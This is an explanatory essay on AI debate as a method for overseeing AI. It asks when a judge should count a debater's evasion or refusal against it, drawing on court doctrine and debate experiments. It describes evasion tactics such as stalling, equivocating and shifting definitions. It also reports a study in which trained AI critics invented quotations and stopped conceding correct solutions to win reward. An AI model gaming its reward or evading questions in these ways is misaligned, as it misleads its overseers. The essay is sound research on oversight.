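# Adverse inferences from evasion and refusal as judging rules for AI debaters

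## AI debate and the problem of the debater who will not answer

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for answers to a question in front of a judge, who decides which debater won. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and could not reliably settle the question alone. Developers can use the verdict to settle the question or to reward the winner during training.

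Debaters do not always answer their opponents' questions. A debater may change the subject, decline to say what it meant by a word, or make a claim without giving the source needed to check it. In law, drawing an adverse inference means treating a party's silence or missing evidence as a reason to think that the truth would have hurt that party. A judge of AI debates could reason the same way, but a debater who honestly does not know the answer will also fail to give one.

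### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, described the original debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though they may give the same answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and a system that trains by debating copies of itself should learn this strategy. Irving and his co-authors said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds.

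"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument to a point that the judge can assess, instead of covering everything there is to say about beaches and climates. This only works if the debaters stay on that line. If Alice answers Bali by switching her own recommendation to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The original design therefore already penalised changing the subject.

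"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment that measured how much a liar gains by staying vague. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. With six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could leave the choice open and count any wrong guess by the judge as a win. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%.

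Experiments with language partly support the central claim. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people who had read a short story debated a question about it before a judge who had not read it. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single expert who had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used AI debaters and little-known topics in science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 but seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4.

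The way a debater argues can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression to sway the reader. Judgments moved 8.6 percentage points toward that side, pooled across debates in which it was right and debates in which it was wrong. The researchers had kept only versions that swayed at least one AI judge, and they did not test non-answers. Still, judges who can be swayed by padding and jargon might also miss a fluent non-answer.

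### Dodging in the 2019 debates

In the second half of 2019 a team at OpenAI ran debates with people standing in for the AI systems. One debater defended the right answer honestly, the other defended a worse one, and the judge had to work out which was which. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics but a careful understanding of the concepts. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When the cube melts, does the water level go down, stay the same or rise?

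The water level stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice fills the same volume that the cube had pushed aside. A layperson can follow this explanation, but a clever opponent can still persuade them that it is wrong.

In the early debates, debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters. These debates did not work reliably, even after the team replaced online crowd workers with smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, attributes much of the trouble to the difficulty of holding the dishonest debater to a definite position. Dishonest debaters ignored questions and requests to focus on one part of the argument, pretended to misunderstand,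 or complained that a question was too badly specified to answer. Judges lost track of which objections had received a reply. In many debates, both people ended up restating slightly different versions of their best point.

In one exchange about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. An air bubble is just a region of very low density, so answering "yes" would have nearly conceded the bubble case, while answering "no" would have required a physical reason that does not exist. Instead of answering, the opponent asked what "density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. Barnes and colleagues interpret the clarifying questions as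 stalling and the final question as an attempt to take control of the debate.

The request for clarification is hard to judge because it sounds reasonable. Someone who understands floating can see that the answer makes no difference, because as long as the ice floats, the water level stays the same whatever the ice's overall density. The judge does not understand floating, which is why the debate is needed.

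More rigid formats brought out a different problem, because a debater pressed to commit to a claim could still choose later what the claim had meant. One debater argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over. The debater could then say that "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together if the opponent attacked the spilling, or only the ice if the opponent attacked the increase in displacement. The team eventually addressed this by letting each debater question earlier copies of the other.

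Barnes and colleagues gave examples of all this but no counts, so a judge cannot learn from their account how much more often dishonest debaters dodge than honest ones do. There is some evidence that honest debaters dodge too. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that their judges had got wrong and found that in 21% of them, or about five debates, the debater defending the right answer had failed to respond to the other side. Those cases come only from debates that ended in error, so they are weak evidence about debates in general, but they show that a failure to respond is not always a sign of guilt.

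### What the judge sees

Here, a non-answer means any response that leaves the question unanswered, whatever the reason. An evasion is a non-answer from a debater who could have answered and chose not to. The judge can see a non-answer but has to guess whether it is an evasion.

An adverse inference is sometimes easy to draw. Irving and colleagues described a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel. If Alice falsely says that a particular pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win, so by not revealing it he admits that she told the truth. The inference is easy because Bob can see the whole picture, he has no better use for his pixel, and nobody can fake one. Courts consider similar questions. In the UK Supreme Court's *Royal Mail Group Ltd (Respondent) v Efobi (Appellant)* (2021), the considerations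 for drawing an inference from a witness's absence include whether the witness was available and what evidence they could have given. A debater arguing about ice in a few hundred characters may not know the answer, or may have used the space for something more important.

Three behaviours raise the problem in text debates, and honest debaters have their own reasons for each.

The most obvious way to avoid answering is to dodge, responding to a question with something else, as in the exchange about uneven ice. An honest debater might do this because the question is unclear or because it has a stronger point to make. Irving and colleagues wanted to allow for the second reason. Competitive debaters lose credit if they don't respond to every argument, but in AI debate it should be enough to expose a flaw in one. A blanket penalty for leaving things unanswered would bring back the burden of responding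 to everything, which they meant to remove.

A debater can also respond to a question without committing to an answer. When its opponent asks whether a claim about the iceberg is true, it says that the claim is wrongly framed and not really true or false. Sometimes that is correct. Barnes and colleagues considered having the judge rule against any debater who makes an ambiguous argument, but rejected the idea because honest debaters inevitably say ambiguous things too.

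The last behaviour is withholding a quotation, step, source or number that the judge or the opponent could check. A debater might assert that the bubble raises the water level through "a known buoyancy effect" without ever showing the calculation. In the single-expert sessions that Michael and colleagues ran for comparison, this contributed to more wrong judgments than any other problem. In 52% of the sessions that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from an expert defending the wrong answer. In the debates, an opponent who had read the same story could supply the missing passage, so the behaviour should matter most where only one debater has the detail. Omission doesn't prove bad faith, since in 46% of the wrongly judged debates the honest debater had failed to present important evidence.

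Honest uncertainty can look like any of these. If a debater is asked how many millimetres the ice cube will sink when its bubble fills with water, but isn't told how big the bubble is, a truthful reply contains no figure, commits to no figure and offers nothing to check. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance, provided that they can successfully argue that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could be rewarded for answering "I don't know" to every question. A harder case is a debater who knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the flaw. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that this debater loses in classic versions of debate.

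### Deciding a question and training a debater

How a penalty for non-answers works depends on what the verdict is for. The judges in the story debates only had to say which answer was right, and they were scored on the probability they gave to that answer. Michael and colleagues deliberately did not tell them to punish lies as heavily as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes. For such a judge, a non-answer is evidence about which answer is right, and it should not change the judge's probability if debaters defending the right answer dodge as often as those defending the wrong one.

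In training, the verdict is a reward meant to change what the debater does next time. Irving and colleagues expected that a trained system could give its answer without a debate, so the lasting product of the debates is the system's habits. It can therefore make sense in training to punish conduct for its own sake. They suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has exposed it, even if the result then fails to answer the original question. Such a result would not help somebody who needs to know about the ice cube today.

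Debaters also adapt to rewards, and may do so in ways the rule-writer did not intend. If a judge deducts points for non-answers, a debater that does not know the answer can avoid the penalty by bluffing, giving a confident and specific answer without any basis. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did not test a penalty for non-answers, but their results show how such pressure works. At Google DeepMind, they trained one model in two roles, a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions. A weaker model voted eight times on each debate. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest.

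In one version, the researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training, when it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. The solver occasionally declared the problem flawed, which can be another way of not answering it.

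Debate training still reached a peak accuracy about two percentage points higher than training without a critic, and held it for longer. But the critic received little reward for admitting that a solution was sound, and largely stopped doing so. A rule that counts every "I don't know" as a loss would similarly push honest debaters to stop admitting ignorance. It would also make non-answers unreliable as evidence, because once debaters have learned to bluff, the remaining non-answers may come from a different mix of honest and dishonest debaters than the one the rule-writer first measured.

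### What a rule has to settle

A rule-writer who has decided which of the two uses the verdict will serve faces these decisions, roughly in this order:

1. When a non-answer may count at all. The debater must at least have had the means to answer, and the question must bear on the dispute.
2. How to put the question, and who decides that the reply was not an answer.
3. Which checkable details a debater owes, and how late in the debate it may produce them.
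4. How far the judge's belief should move. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a non-answer comes from a debater in the wrong than from one in the right.
5. Which consequence to attach, if any, beyond the change in belief. The rule might bar the debater from later relying on a claim that it would not commit to (preclusion), or take away the point or the whole debate (default loss).
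6. What a debater must show before "I don't know" goes unpunished.
7. How to test the rule against debaters that have learned to exploit it, whether by bluffing or by asking questions that no honest opponent could answer.

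## When courts let silence count against a party

English and American courts have had to decide for centuries when a party's silence or missing evidence may count against it. Their rules depend on whether a witness stays away, a record disappears or an accused person refuses to speak. Most of the conditions courts set help establish whether a party with a good case might have done the same, which a debate judge also needs to know. Others protect people from state power, and it is less clear that an AI debater needs them.

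### Missing evidence and absent witnesses

*Armory v Delamirie* (1722), heard in the Court of King's Bench, concerned a chimney sweeper's boy who found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The goldsmith's apprentice pretended to weigh it, took out the stones and gave back the empty socket. The boy sued, and the jury had to value stones it could not see. According to the direction reproduced in Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments*, the Chief Justice told the jurors to assume that the jewel was of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it and showed that it was not.

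This was a strong case for an adverse inference because the goldsmith could have ended the doubt by showing the jewel, and his apprentice had removed the stones on purpose. The jury still could not simply make up a sum, because jewellers testified to the value of the finest jewel that would fit the socket.

Later courts gave more general reasons. In Blatch v Archer (1774), Lord Mansfield said that courts should weigh evidence according to what one side could have produced and the other could have contradicted. In Graves v. United States (1893), the US Supreme Court said that if only one party can produce a witness who would clear the matter up, and that party does not, a court may presume that the testimony would have hurt that party's case. But the Court held that the prosecutor in Graves should not have commented on the absence of the defendant's wife, because the law at the time did not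 let her testify for or against her husband.

The leading modern English statement comes from a birth-injury case, Medical Law Reports' *Wisniewski v Central Manchester HA* (1998). A doctor had failed to attend a woman in labour and then did not appear at the trial, where the court had to decide what he would have done if he had attended. Lord Justice Brooke derived four principles from earlier cases:

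- A court may draw an adverse inference when a witness who could be expected to have important evidence on an issue is absent or silent.
- The inference may strengthen the other side's evidence on that issue, or weaken the evidence of the party that should have called the witness.
- The other side must already have produced some evidence on the issue, however weak.
- A satisfactory reason for the absence rules the inference out. A credible but incomplete reason may reduce its effect or cancel it.

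Judges have since added duties for the party that wants the inference. *Court drawing an adverse inference from the failure of a party* (Hill, 2025) collects the main decisions. In one, Ahuja Investments v Victorygame (2021), the judge required that party to show that its opponent could have called a particular person with important evidence, to say exactly what the court should infer, and to explain how the other evidence supports the inference. The textbook *Phipson on Evidence* adds that the party must explain why it could not have been expected to call the witness itself.

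Even then, courts often refuse to draw the inference. In a 2024 case that Hill describes, the judge declined to draw inferences from the absence of three people, partly because the court had limited the number of witnesses. A debater limited to a few hundred characters is in much the same position, since it can't address everything. In a 2022 case, another judge complained that parties raise these arguments too late for the other side to explain the absence, and often don't identify the issue on which they wanted evidence.

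The UK Supreme Court was less formal in Royal Mail v Efobi. A postman had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 managerial and technical jobs and alleged racial discrimination. Royal Mail called two managers who knew how recruitment worked, but nobody who had rejected one of his applications. The postman asked for inferences that the successful candidates were of a different race and that the recruiters had known his race. Lord Leggatt, who gave the judgment, treated drawing such inferences as a matter of "ordinary rationality" and warned against making it too technical.

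The Court still began by asking exactly what should be inferred, and it rejected both proposed inferences. In the full judgment, published by The National Archives, Lord Leggatt points out that nobody can expect an employer to call witnesses just in case they remember something useful to the other side. The recruiters had also sifted through thousands of applications, and the tribunal had found no reason to believe that they had looked at the postman's place of birth. Even together, the two inferences would not have been enough to suggest discrimination. A debate judge could likewise conclude that a debater "had something to hide" without identifying what it was or whether it matters to the answer.

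Lord Leggatt's approach relies on a decision-maker who knows roughly what an innocent employer would do. A judge of the ice-cube debate doesn't understand floating, so common sense is a poor guide to whether a knowledgeable debater would have answered a particular question. A debate rule therefore needs fixed conditions more than his approach does, at least for deciding whether a non-answer may count at all. Common sense can still help decide how much it counts.

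An inference from a missing record also can't replace the rest of the evidence. In the Court of Appeal case *Alexander Johnstone -v- Fawcett's Garage* (2025), a widower argued that asbestos at a garage had contributed to his wife's fatal cancer. She had worked in an office near the workshop. He argued that because the garage had no records of air monitoring, the trial judge should have accepted his expert's much higher figures for her exposure. But the trial judge had heard evidence about how often the mechanic worked with asbestos, and had rejected the assumptions behind those figures. The appeal judges refused to let an inference override these findings. They added that any records would have covered only the workshop, and that the garage could properly have discarded them by the mid-1990s. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 260* (2025) quotes the judgment at length.

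The appeal judges contrasted this with Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet (2010), in which a shipping company had broken its duty to measure the noise on its boats. A former employee gave detailed evidence of excessive noise, and a captain said more generally that the boats were not that noisy. The company's failure had made the noise hard to prove, so the court in Keefe was willing to read the claimant's evidence generously and the company's critically. In a debate, a non-answer could similarly help the judge choose between two accounts of the same point, but it would not justify setting aside a point the judge has been able to check.

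### Lost and destroyed records

American courts disagreed about whether to draw an adverse inference against a party that lost a record by accident. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists several federal appeals courts that accepted negligence as a sufficient basis, at least in some circumstances. In December 2015, an amendment to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure settled the question for electronic information but left the law on physical evidence unchanged.

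Under the amended rule, a court first asks whether the party had a duty to keep the information. As the law firm Perkins Coie explains, the duty begins when the party is involved in a lawsuit or can reasonably anticipate one. If the party then failed to take reasonable steps to keep the information, and nobody can restore or replace it, the court may order measures to cure any harm to the opponent, but no more than necessary. The court must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information before imposing the most severe measures, which are telling the jury that it may or must presume the information was unfavourable, dismissing the case, and entering judgment by default.

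The committee that wrote the amendment justified this by saying that negligence, even gross negligence, "does not logically support" the inference that the lost evidence was unfavourable (quoted in Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery*). A careless company may lose emails that would have won its case, but someone who deletes emails to keep them from an opponent has probably read them and expects them to help that opponent. Skadden (2018) explains that, for the same reason, a court that finds intent does not need separate proof that the loss harmed the opponent.

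Judges have not always followed the rule. National Law Review's *Road to sanctions paved specific intentions* reports that some courts kept imposing harsh measures for gross negligence, or where the evidence of intent was only circumstantial. *Amended Rule 37(e)* counts more than 60 decisions that ignored the rule altogether, often without explanation. A debate judge might also skip a condition in its instructions, so anyone auditing a debate rule needs to check the judge's decisions as well as the rule's wording.

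In debate, a technical failure is the closest equivalent to negligently losing evidence. A debater may run out of characters halfway through a quotation, or lose access to the document it was quoting. Unless such failures are more common on one side, the judge can infer nothing about the answer from them. The judge cannot observe a debater's intent directly, but can consider whether the debater had the information, understood the question and had another chance to reply.

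The committee's reasoning also depends on the silent party knowing what it is withholding. A company that destroys an email usually knows what was in it. But an AI debater that dodges a question about buoyancy may be wrong about buoyancy, so the dodge shows at most that it expected an answer to hurt its case with the judge. An honest debater might expect the same if the true answer would sound absurd to a judge who doesn't understand the subject.

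### The silence of an accused person

American law gives a defendant at a criminal trial much stronger protection. In Griffin v. California (1965), the US Supreme Court held that jurors may not treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. *The Extraordinary Trajectory of Griffin* (2017) explains that the Court thought an adverse inference would punish defendants for using their Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination.

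The trial judge in Griffin told the jury that it could use the defendant's silence only on facts he could reasonably be expected to explain because he knew about them, and that it could not find him guilty on that basis alone. These limits resemble the conditions in civil cases, but the Supreme Court still prohibited the inference. It mentioned that an innocent person might be too nervous to make a good witness, which is a reason to doubt that silence indicates guilt. Its main objection, however, was that the inference penalized defendants for using their right not to testify, and that objection would apply even if silence were good evidence.

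In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court took a different view and allowed a prison disciplinary board to draw an adverse inference from an inmate's silence at his hearing. The prison put him in "punitive segregation" for 30 days, according to FindLaw. *Legal Consequences of Asserting the Fifth Amendment in Non-criminal Cases* quotes the general rule the Court relied on: in a civil case, a court may draw the inference when a party refuses to testify in response to "probative evidence", meaning evidence that tends to prove something. Civil and criminal cases differ in how far the law protects the person who stays silent, not in how informative the silence is.

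American courts have also excluded silence because it was weak evidence. In United States v. Hale (1975), prosecutors wanted to use a robbery suspect's silence at the police station to undermine his later testimony. The Supreme Court found that the silence was more likely to prejudice the jury than to inform it, so it did not need to decide the constitutional question. The police had just told the suspect that he had a right to remain silent, and he might have been relying on that. A debate rule could create the same ambiguity by explicitly allowing debaters to pass on any question and then counting a pass against them.

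England and Wales allow the inference in criminal cases under section 34 of the *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994*. It can arise when police question a suspect under caution, or charge a suspect, and the suspect fails to mention a fact that the defence later relies on at trial, if the suspect could reasonably have been expected to mention it in the circumstances. When police give the caution, they tell suspects that they need not say anything, but that it may harm their defence if they hold back something they later rely on in court.

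English courts have had to decide when it is reasonable to expect an answer. According to Keane and McKeown (2021), in *The Modern Law of Evidence*, a suspect can be expected to mention facts they readily know, even if the prosecution has not yet disclosed much of its material. A suspect who stayed silent on a lawyer's advice does not automatically escape an adverse inference, because the court can examine that explanation like any other.

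Section 35 of the Act covers defendants who do not testify at trial. Reeds Solicitors' *Adverse Inferences and Remaining Silent* notes that the section makes an exception where the defendant's physical or mental condition makes testifying undesirable. Sections 36 and 37 cover suspects who will not account for an incriminating object, substance or mark, or for their presence at the scene. The officer must first explain to them in ordinary language what a refusal could mean. Section 38 bars a court from convicting anyone solely on such an inference. Before jurors draw an inference from a defendant's silence at trial, the judge must tell them that the burden of proof stays with the prosecution.

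The European Court of Human Rights considered similar rules from Northern Ireland in *John Murray v. the United Kingdom* (1996). Police had entered a Belfast house where the IRA was holding an informer it had forced to record a confession. The Independent reported that the police found Murray pulling the tape out of a cassette machine. He gave no explanation on arrest, under questioning or at trial. The majority held that the inferences drawn from his silence were fair, because the other evidence against him was "formidable" and plainly called for an explanation. They would not have accepted a conviction based solely or mainly on silence. The court did find that denying him a lawyer for the first 48 hours of his detention breached his rights.

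Five of the nineteen judges in *Case of John Murray v. the United Kingdom* thought the inferences were unfair. One of them, Judge Pettiti, cited Griffin and argued that drawing any adverse inference from silence punishes the accused for using a right. This argument applies however strong the other evidence is, just as the Court in Griffin rejected the inference despite the trial judge's careful instructions.

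### Six conditions for a debate judge

No court uses the following list in full, but each condition appears in one or more of these doctrines. A debate judge could require all six before letting a non-answer count:

1. Somebody put a clear question to the debater, and the judge can say exactly what a non-answer would suggest. Efobi failed partly because the inferences he wanted did not follow from the missing witnesses.
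2. The debater knew that a non-answer could count against it, and had a chance to explain itself. The English caution serves this purpose for suspects.
3. The debater had the information, and its opponent could not easily have supplied it instead. The goldsmith had the jewel, but the defendant in Graves could not call his wife.
4. There was good reason to expect an answer, because the point mattered and the debater had room to reply.
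5. No innocent explanation accounts for the non-answer. As in Wisniewski, a partial explanation can reduce the inference without removing it.
6. The opponent has already made some independent case on the point. The non-answer may add to that case but may not replace it.

### Applying the conditions to melting ice

In the 2019 exchange about uneven ice, the dishonest debater responded to a yes-or-no question by asking whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. Barnes and colleagues knew the debater was stalling, but a judge with only the transcript should not have counted this first reply against the debater, because the request for clarification might have been sincere.

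The questioner could have settled this in its next turn by saying, "Keep the overall density constant. Does uneven density change the final water level, yes or no? If you won't say, the judge may conclude that you have no reason to treat an air bubble differently from uneven ice." The questioner would then have removed the ambiguity and warned the opponent what the judge might infer from a refusal. If the opponent still asked for another definition, the judge would have much better grounds for counting the non-answer against it.

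Control of the information is harder to show, because both debaters may understand the physics. Barnes and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows what the other knows. In that case either could explain why uneven ice floats as it does, and the opponent's failure to do so means little. Under *Phipson*'s approach, a judge would ask why the questioner did not supply the explanation itself.

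Only the opponent, however, can say what its own position is, such as whether it accepts that uneven ice leaves the water level unchanged, and what it meant by a word in its own argument. In Barnes and colleagues' worked example, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. The debater that used the phrase should know. If it had no definite meaning in mind, its argument has a gap, and the judge should hear about that too. Section 34 similarly concerns facts that the accused chose to rely on. An adverse inference is therefore safest when a debater fails to answer a question about its own claims.

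There was also good reason to expect an answer about the uneven ice, because the question bore directly on the air bubble. The opponent's reply was about 240 characters long, which left plenty of room for a yes or no if the usual limit of 350 applied.

A debater may have an innocent reason for not answering even after the question has been clarified. If asked whether "displacement" includes the air, it might reply that neither option is right. This could be true, because the word can refer to a volume or to the effect of a weight. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the honest debater should first rephrase the question to meet the objection, and only then show the judge that its opponent is being evasive. If the objection is plausible but does not fully explain the refusal, the judge can follow Wisniewski and give the non-answer less weight.

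The last condition depends on what the questioner has already argued. If it has explained that floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, the non-answer supports that explanation, because it suggests that the opponent can't name a physical difference between a bubble and any other variation in density. If the questioner has explained nothing, the judge has only a refusal. The puzzle has three possible answers, so even a good reason to doubt that the water rises would not show that it stays level rather than falls.

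By contrast, a debater who cannot say how many millimetres the ice will sink without knowing the size of the bubble does not control the information needed to answer. That condition fails, so the judge should draw no inference, even if the question was clear and the debater had plenty of notice.

### Reliability and protection from compulsion

Some of these conditions make silence better evidence, while others protect the silent person. The table separates the two kinds and adds three protections from criminal law.

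| Legal condition | Main reason for it | Use in AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear question | Reliability: anyone may fail to answer an unclear question | Keep |
| Notice | Both: silence means more after a warning, and people can protect themselves | Keep, mainly for reliability |
| Control of the information | Reliability: nobody can produce what they don't have | Keep |
| Reason to expect an answer | Reliability: a party with a good case may skip a minor point | Keep |
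| No innocent explanation | Reliability: the silence may have another cause | Keep |
| Some independent case | Both: silence proves little alone, and the accuser should carry the burden | Keep the weaker civil version |
| Ban on any inference from a defendant's silence at trial | Protection: the inference would penalise a right | No need on this ground |
| Access to a lawyer before questioning | Protection, mostly | No direct equivalent |
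| Exception for a defendant's health | Both: testifying could harm the person, and illness may explain silence | Keep only as an innocent explanation |

Warning a party that silence may count against it is also useful in AI debate, though not for the reason that matters most to a suspect. The warning gives a debater a reason to answer when it can, so the judge should misread fewer innocent non-answers. This assumes that the debater responds to the warning, because a model that ignores its instructions will look evasive whether it is right or wrong.

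The need for an independent case is more open to dispute, because a non-answer could be informative even if the questioner had produced no evidence of its own. But a debater that could win on its opponent's silence alone would have little reason to argue, and could spend the debate asking questions. The standard in Wisniewski, "some evidence, however weak", would be enough to prevent this. Criminal courts demand more because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Most debates have no such imbalance, but a debate about whether some code is safe to run might. There the developer could reasonably require a stronger case before letting a non-answer count in favour of "safe".

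The case for Griffin's ban is much weaker in AI debate. The ban protects a person whom the state wants to imprison, and who would otherwise have to choose between speaking and being penalised for silence. A developer sets up a debate to get information from the debaters, and losing is not a criminal punishment. The same is true for volunteers who stand in for AI debaters, although they keep whatever rights they have outside the game. A developer might still want to let debaters stay silent for practical reasons. Some game theorists, for example, argue that a right to silence helps innocent suspects by giving guilty ones an alternative to lying.

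Courts chose these conditions through argument and experience, without measuring how often silent parties were in the wrong. The conditions can therefore help a rule-writer exclude non-answers that probably mean nothing, but not measure how much the remaining ones mean. They also work only if the judge can recognise a non-answer, which is difficult when a debater replies fluently and at length to a slightly different question.

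## Putting the question and recognising an evasive answer

A rule-writer can make dodges easier to spot by controlling how debaters question each other and by helping the judge interpret the replies. The OpenAI team that ran the 2019 debates worked on the questioning. Most evidence about interpreting replies comes from politics, where psychologists have tested whether audiences notice a dodge and computer scientists have trained models to classify politicians' answers.

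### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

The OpenAI team's method is cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent. Barnes and colleagues made it part of a structured debate. In each round, a debater supports its position with two to four claims totalling at most 250 characters, and its opponent may object to any of them. If the debater contests an objection, the next round can be about that objection alone. The debate narrows this way until the judge has one small dispute to decide.

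Cross-examination has these steps:

1. A debater picks something its opponent wrote earlier, such as a claim, an objection or the answer to a previous question.
2. The debater writes a question about it, using at most 200 characters.
3. The people running the debate restore a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text. The copy has seen nothing that came later.
4. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
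5. The questioner may repeat the question a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to quote to the judge.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it doesn't use up the judge's attention. The live opponent can pick whichever meaning protects the claim under attack. Questioning a copy of the opponent from before the attack helps because the copy can't tell which meaning will turn out to be convenient.

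*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a simpler version. At any point, a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the current debate and ask it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. The answer then goes back into the main debate.

People can't forget on demand, so the OpenAI team sketched alternatives for debates between humans. In one, each side has two members, one of whom waits outside. If a debater suspects that an opponent has changed their story, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the relevant point, and answers the same question. The questioner's partner then sees both answers. If that partner correctly guesses which answer came from the person outside, the questioner's side wins the debate. The OpenAI team had not tested this version.

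### The iceberg question

The dishonest debater argues that once the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over. Cross-examination can settle what this argument meant. The honest debater asks a copy of that debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air or only the ice. Barnes and colleagues work through three cases of what happens next.

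Suppose the copy usually says that it meant only the ice. The honest debater then attacks the step from displacement to spilling. The ice may well push aside more water once it sinks lower, but the air inside also took up room below the waterline. Water spills only if the total volume of ice and air below the waterline increases, and the argument no longer shows that it does.

Suppose instead that the copy usually says that by "the iceberg" it meant the ice and the air. The honest debater can then attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air has escaped, so part of what the copy calls the iceberg has not sunk.

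In the remaining case, the copy refuses to answer or says that neither option is right. The honest debater should then reword the question before accusing the copy of evasion.

Committing to either meaning exposes the flaw, because neither supports the whole argument. The dishonest debater could instead try to use both meanings by answering differently at different times. But the copies can't communicate, and the questioner can ask repeatedly. If each copy is equally likely to give either meaning, the chance that ten copies all agree is about 1 in 500, so the questioner will almost always have two contradictory answers to show the judge.

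The team also gives an arithmetical example. A debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four, and supports this by saying that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". There are two if "between" includes 5, but the debater must then count 5 twice to reach a total of five. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The copy says that it meant numbers greater than 5, so the judge can settle the debate by counting.

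There is also a mathematical case for cross-examination. Suppose a very long computation holds so much in memory at each step that a debater can't write out the full state for the judge. A dishonest debater gives a false result and describes the states at the start, middle and end only vaguely. The honest debater knows that one half of the computation must contain an error, but can't tell which half to challenge because a huge number of possible middle states fit the description.

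With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask earlier copies for single digits of the middle state. If the copies answer consistently, they have in effect committed to one state, and the honest debater can work out which half is wrong. It then repeats the process on that half until only one step is in dispute. In the formal model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is a larger class.

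That result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the same knowledge. One commenter on the writeup doubted the second assumption even for identical copies, since each might focus on understanding its own position. The evidence from real debates is also thin. Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they give no success rates.

### Debaters who commit to nothing

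Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that judges should penalise debaters who are inconsistent under cross-examination. A debater that answers honestly is unlikely to incur this penalty, which gives honest strategies an advantage, so training should push debaters toward them. A critic replied that the developer would then be training for both persuading the judge and staying consistent, and would have no clear way to weigh inconsistencies across many smaller arguments.

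A more serious problem for a rule about non-answers is that a debater can be consistent without answering the question. Ten copies that all reply "the question is badly framed" have not contradicted each other. Shah's argument therefore supports penalising contradictions, but a debater that never commits to an answer would escape the penalty.

Barnes and colleagues named a "very evasive" debater as the main thing that would break their argument for cross-examination, because such a debater says nothing specific enough to attack or contradict. They still hoped the method would work, since a debater has to make specific claims to advance an argument, and one that won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to use it later. This reasoning is more convincing for a debater that has to build a case than for one that can win just by casting doubt on its opponent's.

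Honest debaters are ambiguous too, often for lack of room, so failing every ambiguous debater would not solve the problem. In the physics debates, even "weight" had two reasonable meanings, which differ slightly because the surrounding air also buoys the iceberg up. Nobody can clarify every such term for a layperson in 250 characters. Debate also breaks an argument into small pieces, and each piece loses some of the context that made its meaning clear. But the judge can fairly ask a debater to clear up an ambiguity once somebody has pointed it out.

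A year after the first experiments, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed evasiveness and ambiguity as separate problems. They used cross-examination to address ambiguity and the structured format to address evasiveness. In that format, the next round is about a disputed claim whether or not the debater wants to discuss it. This makes it harder to steer the debate elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee that the debater will answer the objection in that round.

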